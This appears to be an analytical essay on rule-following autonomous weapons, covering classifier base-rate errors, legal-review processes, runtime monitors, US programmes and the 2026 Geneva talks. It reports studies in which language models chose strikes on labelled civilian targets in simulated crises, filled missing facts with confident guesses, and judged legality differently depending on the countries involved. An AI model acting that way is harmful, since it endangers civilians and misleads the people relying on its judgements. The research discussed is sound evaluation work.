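The most serious weakness is that the engine refers only the cases it identifies as unclear. If it classifies an unmarked ambulance as an ordinary military lorry with high confidence, none of the open terms affects the verdict, so it does not refer the case to anyone.

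## Turning sensor data into the facts that rules test

Better rules wouldn't save an unmarked ambulance that a weapon misclassifies as a military lorry, because the error happens before the rule engine applies them. Most designers of rule-following weapons leave this problem to others.

Arkin's team assumes that a robot can tell targets apart accurately and measure its own uncertainty "despite the fog of war", and calls this "a major assumption of this research". The team also left open how the governor would combine evidence from different sources. The Naval Postgraduate School group assumes that a vehicle can recognise its constraints, and the Amsterdam group assumes that its distinction module works. Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but each group's results hold only if somebody else supplies correct facts.

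### Certainty measures and thresholds

The governor doesn't need perfect perception. In the design, the perception system gives each thing it detects a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty measure $\lambda$, which is easiest to read as a probability. Before each mission, people set a threshold $\tau_c$ for each class $c$. For a detected object $s$, the comparison is

$$\text{Identified}(s,c) \;\Leftrightarrow\; \lambda(s) \ge \tau_c$$

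If the threshold for identifying combatants is 0.95, the rules treat a person identified with a certainty of 0.96 exactly like one identified with a certainty of 0.999. Below the threshold, the robot does not attack, though it can move to get a better view.

Separate thresholds for each class are useful because some classification mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose a building has a 30% chance of being a hospital. With a threshold of 95% for every class, the building doesn't count as a hospital, so the rule against attacking hospitals doesn't protect it. The threshold therefore needs to be high for facts that permit an attack and low, perhaps 5%, for facts that forbid one.

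Choosing the number is a moral decision. Suppose a commander thinks that killing a civilian by mistake is $k$ times as bad as letting a combatant go. If $P$ is the probability that the person is a combatant, attacking has the lower expected cost only if

$$(1-P)\,k < P, \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

A threshold of 95% corresponds to $k = 19$, and 99% to $k = 99$. Someone who rejects such trade-offs will reject the formula too, but a fixed threshold implies a value of $k$ whether or not anyone has thought about it. A classifier can at best estimate $P$ and can't determine how high $P$ has to be. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection will decline if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment.

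Testing each fact separately also hides the combined uncertainty. If an attack is lawful only when five independent facts are true, and each has a probability of 95%, the chance that all five are true is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. Nearly one such attack in four would be unlawful, even though every fact passes its threshold. A designer could avoid this by also setting a threshold for the probability that all five facts are true.

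### How a classifier that is 99% accurate can be wrong half the time

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians. It scans a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants.

- Of the 100 combatants, it labels 99 as combatants and misses one.
- Of the 9,900 civilians, it labels 9,801 correctly and 99 as combatants.

It has labelled 198 people as combatants, and half of them are civilians. Bayes' theorem gives the same result:

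$$P(\text{combatant} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.01}{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} = 0.5$$

The mistakes are this common because civilians far outnumber combatants. The same classifier gives very different results in places where that ratio is different.

| Combatants among those scanned | People labelled "combatant", per 10,000 | Labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 99% |
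| 1 in 10 | 1,080 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 198 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 110 | 9% |
| None | 100 | 0% |

A rule might begin "if the target is identified as a combatant". In the town, the engine receives this condition as true for 198 people, and 99 of them are civilians. Unless something else in the rule set protects the civilians, the engine permits attacks on all 198 people. The log would show an identified target and a correctly applied rule each time. A lawyer who reads the rule will probably take "identified" to mean that the person is a combatant, but here it means only that the person has an even chance of being one.

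A high threshold doesn't automatically solve this. Suppose the developers trained the classifier on equal numbers of combatants and civilians, and its scores are accurate for that mix. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 that the person is a combatant. In the town, the odds before classification are 1 to 99, so the two cancel out and the person is equally likely to be a combatant or a civilian. A 95% probability that the person is a combatant would require a score of about 0.9995.

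The governor's mission-specific thresholds let a planner correct for this, but only if the planner has a good estimate of how many combatants there are. The estimate can also go out of date during the mission, for example when a market opens and the streets fill with civilians.

Small losses of accuracy matter too. If the classifier labels only 97% of civilians correctly, it will label 297 of them as combatants instead of 99, and three out of four people it labels as combatants will be civilians. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes how accuracy can fall during a war. The surroundings, soldiers' uniforms or legal definitions change, and the classifier's training no longer matches what it has to classify. The paper doesn't measure how quickly accuracy falls.

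### What a sensor can register

Some of the facts that rules test are physical, such as the weapon's position or the presence of a red cross on a roof. Sensors can get these wrong, but testers can compare the readings with the actual conditions and count the errors.

Even here, the public evidence is limited. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 papers from 2013 to 2023 and found that object recognition had improved a lot but still had trouble in complex environments and with tasks slightly different from its training. More recently, the US Defense Department claimed that new software had cut the time needed to validate information about civilian surroundings by 97% in an Army exercise. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) points out that nobody has independently verified this, and that a faster check isn't necessarily more accurate.

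Other facts depend on what people intend or what their legal status is. A camera can register that a man has raised his hands, but whether he is surrendering depends on why he raised them. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, discusses a story told by the former American soldier Paul Scharre. A little girl herding goats circled his sniper team in Afghanistan and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Sensors might detect the girl, the goats, her path and a radio signal. To establish that she was taking part in the fighting, someone would also have to know what she was saying and to whom. (The soldiers didn't shoot her. Scharre's point is that a machine might have, and perhaps legally.)

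The story is an anecdote, so it can't show how often machines would misjudge such cases. Measuring that would be hard, because testers would need a reliable record of what each person intended. They could film actors pretending to surrender, but real people in a battle may behave differently.

Devitt also explains why a correct label isn't enough. Suppose a system labels a man as a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, is treating him. He is a civilian, but the charity also treats wounded fighters, so the label is correct only by luck. Devitt suggests a stricter test from the philosopher Robert Nozick, under which a label doesn't count as knowledge if the system would still have applied it had it been false. This label fails the test because the system would have labelled the man a civilian even if he had been a wounded fighter in the charity's care. Developers could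 apply the test by showing a classifier pairs of scenes that differ only in the relevant fact and checking that the label changes.

### Language models that apply the law to described situations

Large language models might seem able to help, because they can interpret descriptions that no programmer foresaw. *Large Language Models and International Law* (Deeks and Hollis, 2025) argues that these models could help lawyers interpret international law and assess whether specific acts are legal. Armed forces already have chatbots, such as GenAI.mil in the United States and DefGPT in the Netherlands. *Legaid*, a University of Amsterdam study of AI legal assistants for the military, predicts that commanders will use such tools for legal advice.

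The models are good at recognising blatant violations. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models prompts that explicitly violated IHL, and most of the models refused them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports that most models refused over 90% of 322 prompts in what seems to be the same test. But the prompts made the user's intent clear, for example by asking how to target civilians.

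The models also know the rules fairly well. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests 21 models, many of them small or fairly old, on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American manuals on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The average scores it lists range from 81.1% to 95.4%, though even the stronger models did worse on questions about detainees and moral reasoning. In one sample question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm isn't excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 deaths *would* be excessive, but a rule engine would need the model to decide that.

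*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. It turned 136 real engagements since 1945 into anonymous scenarios and asked nine models what to do. Three military lawyers broke the legal principles down into checklists, which three language models used to mark the answers. The share of legal constraints that each model's answers met ranged from 92.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31.0% for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing the small models to save memory made them much worse, and Llama's score fell to 7.5%. This matters for a weapon that has to carry its own computer. The top scores may be less reliable because the two highest-scoring models were also among the three judges.

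Li and colleagues also removed parts of the descriptions or added contradictory reports. When much was missing, the models generally didn't become more cautious or ask for clarification. If a description still gave troop numbers but no longer covered terrain and civilians, the models often just compared the numbers. When reports conflicted, they tended to pick one and ignore the other. A weapon that did this would fill gaps in its facts with confident guesses that a threshold wouldn't stop.

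Even when a target is correctly labelled as civilian, a model may still choose to strike it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which three older models each controlled six imaginary countries. The options included strikes on targets with plain labels such as "civilian hospital" and "refugee camp". Gemini-2.5 chose at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The models were playing a strategic game, so these results don't predict how they would behave as legal advisers. The results do suggest that correct facts should go to a component that enforces the rules, not just to a model that can recite them.

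A model's answer may also depend on who is fighting. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 5,600 pairs of legal scenarios that were identical except that two countries swapped places as attacker and victim. It compared the answers within each pair on a scale from 0 (even-handed) to 15. All seven models were less even-handed, by between 0.50 and 2.11 points, when the countries were in conflict or tension with each other than when they were fictional or uncontroversial. Rewording the opening sentence also changed the answers substantially, but less than swapping the countries did.

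Removing the countries' names before the model reads the facts might reduce this bias but may not be enough. Li and colleagues removed the names from their scenarios, and all three commercial models still refused some of those based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any from the former Soviet Union.

### Could a model fill in the terms of a rule?

These studies provide almost no evidence that language models could supply the facts. The models received written descriptions, so someone had already put the scene into words and chosen what to include. If a description omits a hospital because no sensor detected it, nothing in the description would lead the model to account for it.

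Using a model to interpret a vague term is more plausible, particularly if lawyers first break the term down into a checklist. Li and colleagues had five models judge 27 decisions. On average, the models agreed with human experts in 88.9% of cases when using the lawyers' checklists, but in only 71.1% when relying on their own legal judgement.

For a weapon, missing a violation is much worse than raising a false alarm. The published percentages imply that the experts considered 14 of the 27 decisions unlawful. Each model missed one to three of these with the checklists and four to six without them. The sample is small and newer models may do better, but even the best result here means permitting one unlawful attack in 14.

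This error rate is too high for a model whose output can permit an attack. It would be safer to let the model only add reasons to hold fire. Under the hospital rule, the engine would never accept a model's classification of activity in the building as harmful to the enemy, since that could remove the hospital's protection. It could accept a classification of the activity as medical, which would keep the protection in place. Mistakes would then prevent some lawful attacks, and the formal rules would still apply to everything the model missed.

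Shoker and Dorsey add that a good score on a fixed test is weak evidence of how a model will perform in a real targeting process, where people work under pressure and may defer to the machine. They write that American forces have already used language models to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, but that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell don't cover international law or military decisions.

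### Holding fire, looking again and choosing the setting

Designers can reasonably reply that a weapon doesn't have to act on doubtful facts. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally confirms a target with its camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses contact and has only the camera left, it may have to withdraw. A formal engine can enforce this strictly, as long as its rules distinguish "unknown" from "false".

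Holding fire helps only if the weapon's estimate of its own certainty is reliable, and an enemy will try to corrupt that estimate. In another of Devitt's examples, an enemy secretly takes over a tank's data feed and inserts false reports of civilians near a building, so the crew holds fire. The enemy could also delete reports of real civilians to provoke an atrocity, and the certainty measure might stay high in both cases.

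The weapon can also check a target with a second sensor before it fires. Suppose this sensor is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Of the 99 civilians wrongly labelled as combatants in the town, about one would be wrongly labelled again, while 98 of the 99 correctly labelled combatants would be confirmed. The share of correct combatant labels would rise from 50% to 99%. If both sensors make the same mistakes, for instance because both misclassify a spade as a rifle, the share stays at 50%.

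The same applies to human checks. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000. A person who has already seen the machine's label and then looks at the same image for 20 seconds is unlikely to provide an independent check.

Restricting the mission is probably the most reliable remedy, and it can also raise the base rate. In a closed area where half the objects the classifier examines are targets, the classifier from the town would be right 99% of the time. If the only permitted targets are warships, the rules also depend mostly on physical facts, which testers can check. But if the warships leave and only fishing boats remain, the classifier will still wrongly label about one boat in a hundred as a warship.

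## Showing that the rules are followed: verification, legal review and current programmes

Before a state fields a rule-following weapon, it needs evidence that the weapon follows its rules. Engineers can mathematically prove some properties of the software that reasons over facts, but they have to rely mostly on tests for the software that produces those facts.

### Checking every case

A program's state at any moment consists of the facts it has, the rules in force and the step it has reached. Ordinary testing tries some of these states. A model checker, a program that verifies other programs, checks whether any state that the program or a model of it can reach breaks a stated property. If one does, the checker returns the steps that led there. Otherwise, the property holds in every case the model covers.

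Model checking helps most with timing. Suppose the engine permits an attack, a report then arrives that the crew has surrendered, and the trigger still acts on the earlier permission. The rules are correct and the engine applied them correctly, but the weapon fires on people who have surrendered. Testers could run the system for weeks without hitting that exact order of events, whereas a model checker tries every order the model allows.

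Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied the method to a consequence engine, which simulates each available action before the robot chooses one. In the original experiment, a small robot heads for a target while other robots, standing in for people, head for a hole. The robot can divert them by getting in their way, at the risk of a collision. For each action, the engine adds up the severity of the harm it predicts to people and keeps the actions with the lowest total. From those, it chooses the action with the least predicted harm to the robot.

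To test the engine by itself, Dennis and colleagues gave it four abstract actions. Each could have any mix of four results: a person falls in the hole, the robot falls in, a person is in a collision, or the robot is. That makes 16 mixes for one action and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ combinations for all four. The checker explored every combination and proved this property:

$$\Box\big(\text{Selected}(a_1) \land \text{Falls}(a_1) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Falls}(a_2) \land \text{Falls}(a_3) \land \text{Falls}(a_4)\big)$$

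Here $\Box$ means "always", and $\text{Falls}(a)$ means that the engine *predicts* that action $a$ will end with a person in the hole. So the engine selects such an action only if it predicts that every alternative will end the same way.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their approach depends on someone else setting the priorities and on the simulator predicting well. They also acknowledge that the engine considers only one action at a time, so it can't avoid a move that leaves it with only bad options later.

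Another limitation of the test is that it gave each action at most one fall and one collision involving a person, although the engine is meant to add up harm to several people. With the scores suggested for the original experiment (4 for a collision, 10 for a fall), three collisions total 12, which is worse than one fall. The engine would then choose the fall over an available alternative without one, which may be the right choice but means the property no longer holds.

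The team also checked the engine in a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people. They proved that the robot always reached its target and never lost a person it believed to be in danger and could safely reach. Even so, the second person fell into the hole with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to a far corner, which put the hole between it and that person. In the original experiment with physical robots, the robot saved at least one of two people in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The proof doesn't apply to those runs, because Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the software in another language and simplify the world to make it finite.

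Proofs that an unmanned aircraft picks the least unethical plan have a similar limit. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe a system called ETHAN. Its proof depends on the planner labelling each plan beforehand with the principles it violates, such as "do not collide with people".

### Why the proof stops at the sensors

A model checker needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. A rule engine's rules provide one, but nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly those images that show a hospital, which is why developers use machine learning to recognise them. Engineers can't test every possible image either, because even a 100 by 100 picture in which each pixel is either black or white has $2^{10{,}000}$ versions. They can prove narrower things about a learned classifier, for example that slightly brightening one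 particular picture doesn't change its label, but such a proof doesn't show that the label is correct.

Dennis and Fisher propose separating the part that gathers evidence from the part that reasons over it, so that engineers can verify the reasoning without also having to verify the evidence. The separation shows exactly how much the proof is worth. If the rules capture the law and the engine applies them correctly, then

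$$P(\text{unlawful attack}) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one relevant fact is wrong})$$

This is useful because it rules out one source of error completely. But in the town where half the people labelled "combatant" are civilians, the right-hand side is at least 50% for an attack on anyone with that label, even with a perfect engine.

Testers have to estimate that probability by sampling. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$ only if this chance is no more than 5%. That takes about 300 failure-free trials for a rate of one in 100, 3,000 for one in 1,000, and 30,000 for one in 10,000. If the system fails once during testing, the number of trials needed for a rate of one in 1,000 rises from 3,000 to more than 4,700.

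These figures also hold only if the trials resemble the war. An enemy who disguises lorries as ambulances changes the mix of scenes, and trials on the old mix, however many, cannot measure how well the classifier performs on the new one.

### Monitors that work during the mission

A runtime monitor checks the weapon while it operates. Arkin's governor and SLEEC@run.time are both runtime monitors, though SLEEC@run.time enforces its rules more slowly. *Compliance by Design II* (2026), a legal commentary from the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes the version that American companies are building into combat aircraft, in line with the industry standard ASTM F3269-21. This monitor keeps the complex software within limits that testers have validated. If the software is about to exceed them, the monitor switches to a simpler mode or hands control to a person.

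The monitor only has to intervene before the complex software breaks a rule; it doesn't have to predict everything the software might do. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second that needs ten seconds to turn back has to start turning two kilometres before it reaches a forbidden zone. Testers can measure that distance, and a monitor this simple is small enough to verify formally.

Monitors work well for checking position, altitude, time and remaining fuel. They don't help much with surrender or excessive harm, because a monitor that tests for surrender also needs a perception system, which may make the same mistakes as the weapon's. Jamming can also disrupt the position data that simple monitors depend on.

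### What a legal review examines

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The review concerns the weapon and its expected uses, so passing it doesn't make any particular attack lawful. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but conducts an equivalent review. According to the Lieber Institute, US reviewers examine whether a system's design and operational profile allow compliance with IHL under realistic conditions.

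A reviewer of a rule-following weapon would want to see the rule set, the proofs about the engine, the classifier's error rates, and the places and targets for which testers measured those rates. Companies may not hand all of this over. The Lieber Institute notes that many commercial packages depend on proprietary algorithms, which limits how closely a government can examine them. Traditional reviews dealt with software that stayed fixed once the weapon was in service, but developers can now update an aircraft's software by radio.

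Article 36 requires legal review of a "new" weapon or method but doesn't specify how much an existing one has to change before it counts as new, so it is unclear whether each new rule set needs its own review. A full review of every rule set would be unworkable because rules of engagement can change overnight. But if no rule set needed review, a commander could turn an approved weapon into a quite different one by loading a new target list.

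A reasonable compromise would be to review the outer limits once and then check each later file against them. The new file may be stricter, but it must never permit an attack that the reviewed rules forbid:

$$\forall s:\ \text{Permitted}_{\text{new}}(s) \Rightarrow \text{Permitted}_{\text{reviewed}}(s)$$

Software can check this for every situation $s$ in the vocabulary, at least when the rules use simple logic. A file that widens the no-strike distance around clinics from 300 to 500 metres passes in seconds, while one that adds fishing boats to the target list fails and goes to the lawyers.

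This check is unreliable if the two files define "medical site" differently, because the formula then compares different things. It also does not cover duties to act, so a file that stopped a weapon from sending a required warning would pass.

An update to the classifier is a bigger problem than a new rule file, although it looks less like a legal matter. The rules stay as the lawyers approved them, but the facts fed into every rule may change. The 3,000 failure-free trials tested the old classifier. Developers can argue that most of that evidence still holds after a small update, but they need new tests to show it. Weapons that learn during a mission are the extreme case, because nobody has tested the program that fires. Lundgren and Wood think such weapons almost certainly couldn't go through the testing and verification that armed forces require.

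It may be unclear which equipment needs a review. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third system attack it, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the definition that the UN expert group adopted in September, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which would probably have excluded a weather station that only sends data to a missile battery. Read literally, the new wording might require states to review equipment that is not a weapon. It is not clear whether the experts intended this.

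### What American policy requires

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with exceptions such as supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and again after changes, including those that come from machine learning.

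In June 2026, the Lieber Institute's commentary still assessed new combat software against this directive. It warned that an operator who can intervene may not really be exercising judgement, especially when supervising several aircraft at high speed. The directive requires weapons to operate consistently with the law of war and applicable rules of engagement, but it does not require builders to achieve this with a formal rule set.

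### A standard connection for combat aircraft

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly alongside piloted ones and carry out sensing, jamming and strike missions. In April 2026 it requested nearly $1 billion for the first batch. It doesn't want to depend on one supplier for the software that flies the aircraft, so it owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), which lets different companies' software run on different aircraft.

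In February 2026, the Air Force announced that it had validated A-GRA on more than one type of aircraft. In one test, software by Collins Aerospace flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A for four hours. An operator on the ground gave high-level commands, the software carried them out, and the operator could intervene throughout.

According to the Lieber Institute, the validation confirmed that autonomy software and aircraft systems could exchange data without modifications for each vendor. The Institute describes common interfaces, but no shared rules of conduct and no component that checks attacks against such rules. As described, A-GRA standardises how the software connects to the aircraft and leaves restraint to the people who write the software and the operators who supervise it.

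The Lieber Institute argues that such tests produce logs and simulation records that can support a legal review. That's true, but a four-hour flight provides very little evidence. Even if nothing went wrong, it would show with 95% confidence only that faults occur less than about once every 80 minutes on average. The test covered flying and following commands, which are much easier to assess than proportionality.

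Still, a standard connection would be a convenient place for a governor. The Air Force could put one government-owned rule engine between any company's software and the weapons, and review that engine once. During a three-hour demonstration flight in April 2026, Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ test aircraft switched control among autonomy software from three companies. If each company had built its own conduct rules into its software, the aircraft's rules could have changed in mid-air. A separate governor would have kept them the same. It would also simplify legal review, since without one, three software packages on two types of aircraft with five rule sets make 30 combinations for lawyers to consider.

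### Measuring ethical difficulty

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-term research for the American military, set up the ASIMOV programme in 2024 to measure how well autonomous systems handle ethical problems. The name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. The programme aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a situation and a system's readiness to operate in it, and doesn't build weapons. Guided by the Defense Department's five principles for responsible AI, its contractors develop software that generates many variations of a scenario with increasing ethical difficulty.

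A difficulty scale would fill a gap, because a weapon that passes 99% of its tests may have had only easy ones. A tank alone on a road is an easier case than a tank with a school bus behind it, and a generator could produce thousands of cases in between. But the benchmark needs correct answers, which military lawyers can supply only for the clear cases. Lawyers disagree about the hardest cases, so a low score there might mean only that the system agreed with a different group of lawyers. The people who build the scale also have to decide what makes one case harder than another, so a benchmark for ethics can't be entirely neutral between ethical theories.

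### The talks in Geneva

An international agreement could in principle give designers a common standard to test against. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, summarises the elements the UN expert group agreed on 4 September 2026 and the review conference endorsed in November. Several concern things an engineer could measure.

| Agreed element | What a tester could measure | What someone still has to decide |
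|---|---|---|
| Suitable limits on target types, duration, area and scale | Whether the weapon stays within a given limit | The limits |
| A way to stop or disable the weapon, where feasible | Whether the command works, and how quickly | How quickly it has to work, and when it isn't feasible |
| Measures against bias in data and models | Error rates in different places and for different groups | The highest acceptable rate |
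| Measures against over-reliance on the machine | How often operators notice a deliberate mistake | How often is enough |

So the elements list what designers should control but set no threshold for compliance. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained in a working paper that the experts had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of IHL. The final text omits a ban on weapons that behave unpredictably, although the ban had wide support.

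Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also dropped its references to predictability and reliability, and to the design and development of weapons, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. These deletions matter for verification because reliability is the property testers know best how to measure. Some of the idea survives in a requirement, which the group's chair describes in a United Nations transcript, that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A legal review could use this requirement, but it doesn't specify how accurate the understanding has to be.

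The review conference ended on 20 November and agreed a two-year mandate for the experts. They will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report in 2028 with a recommendation on whether the instrument should be binding. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had wanted negotiations on a new protocol, with a draft in 2027. The United States had proposed a non-binding document with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that states could adapt it more easily as technology changes. Three weeks earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had voted to call for negotiations, with five against (the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus) and nine abstentions.

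The new mandate leaves some room for measurable rules, because the document is supposed to set out concretely how states should implement IHL. But the experts work by consensus, so a single country can block a numerical limit. The transcript records Russia's view that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye telling the expert group that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards. Numerical limits by 2028 therefore seem unlikely, and any binding protocol would apply only to the states that joined it. For now, national reviewers and commanders will probably have to set the pass marks that designers work to.
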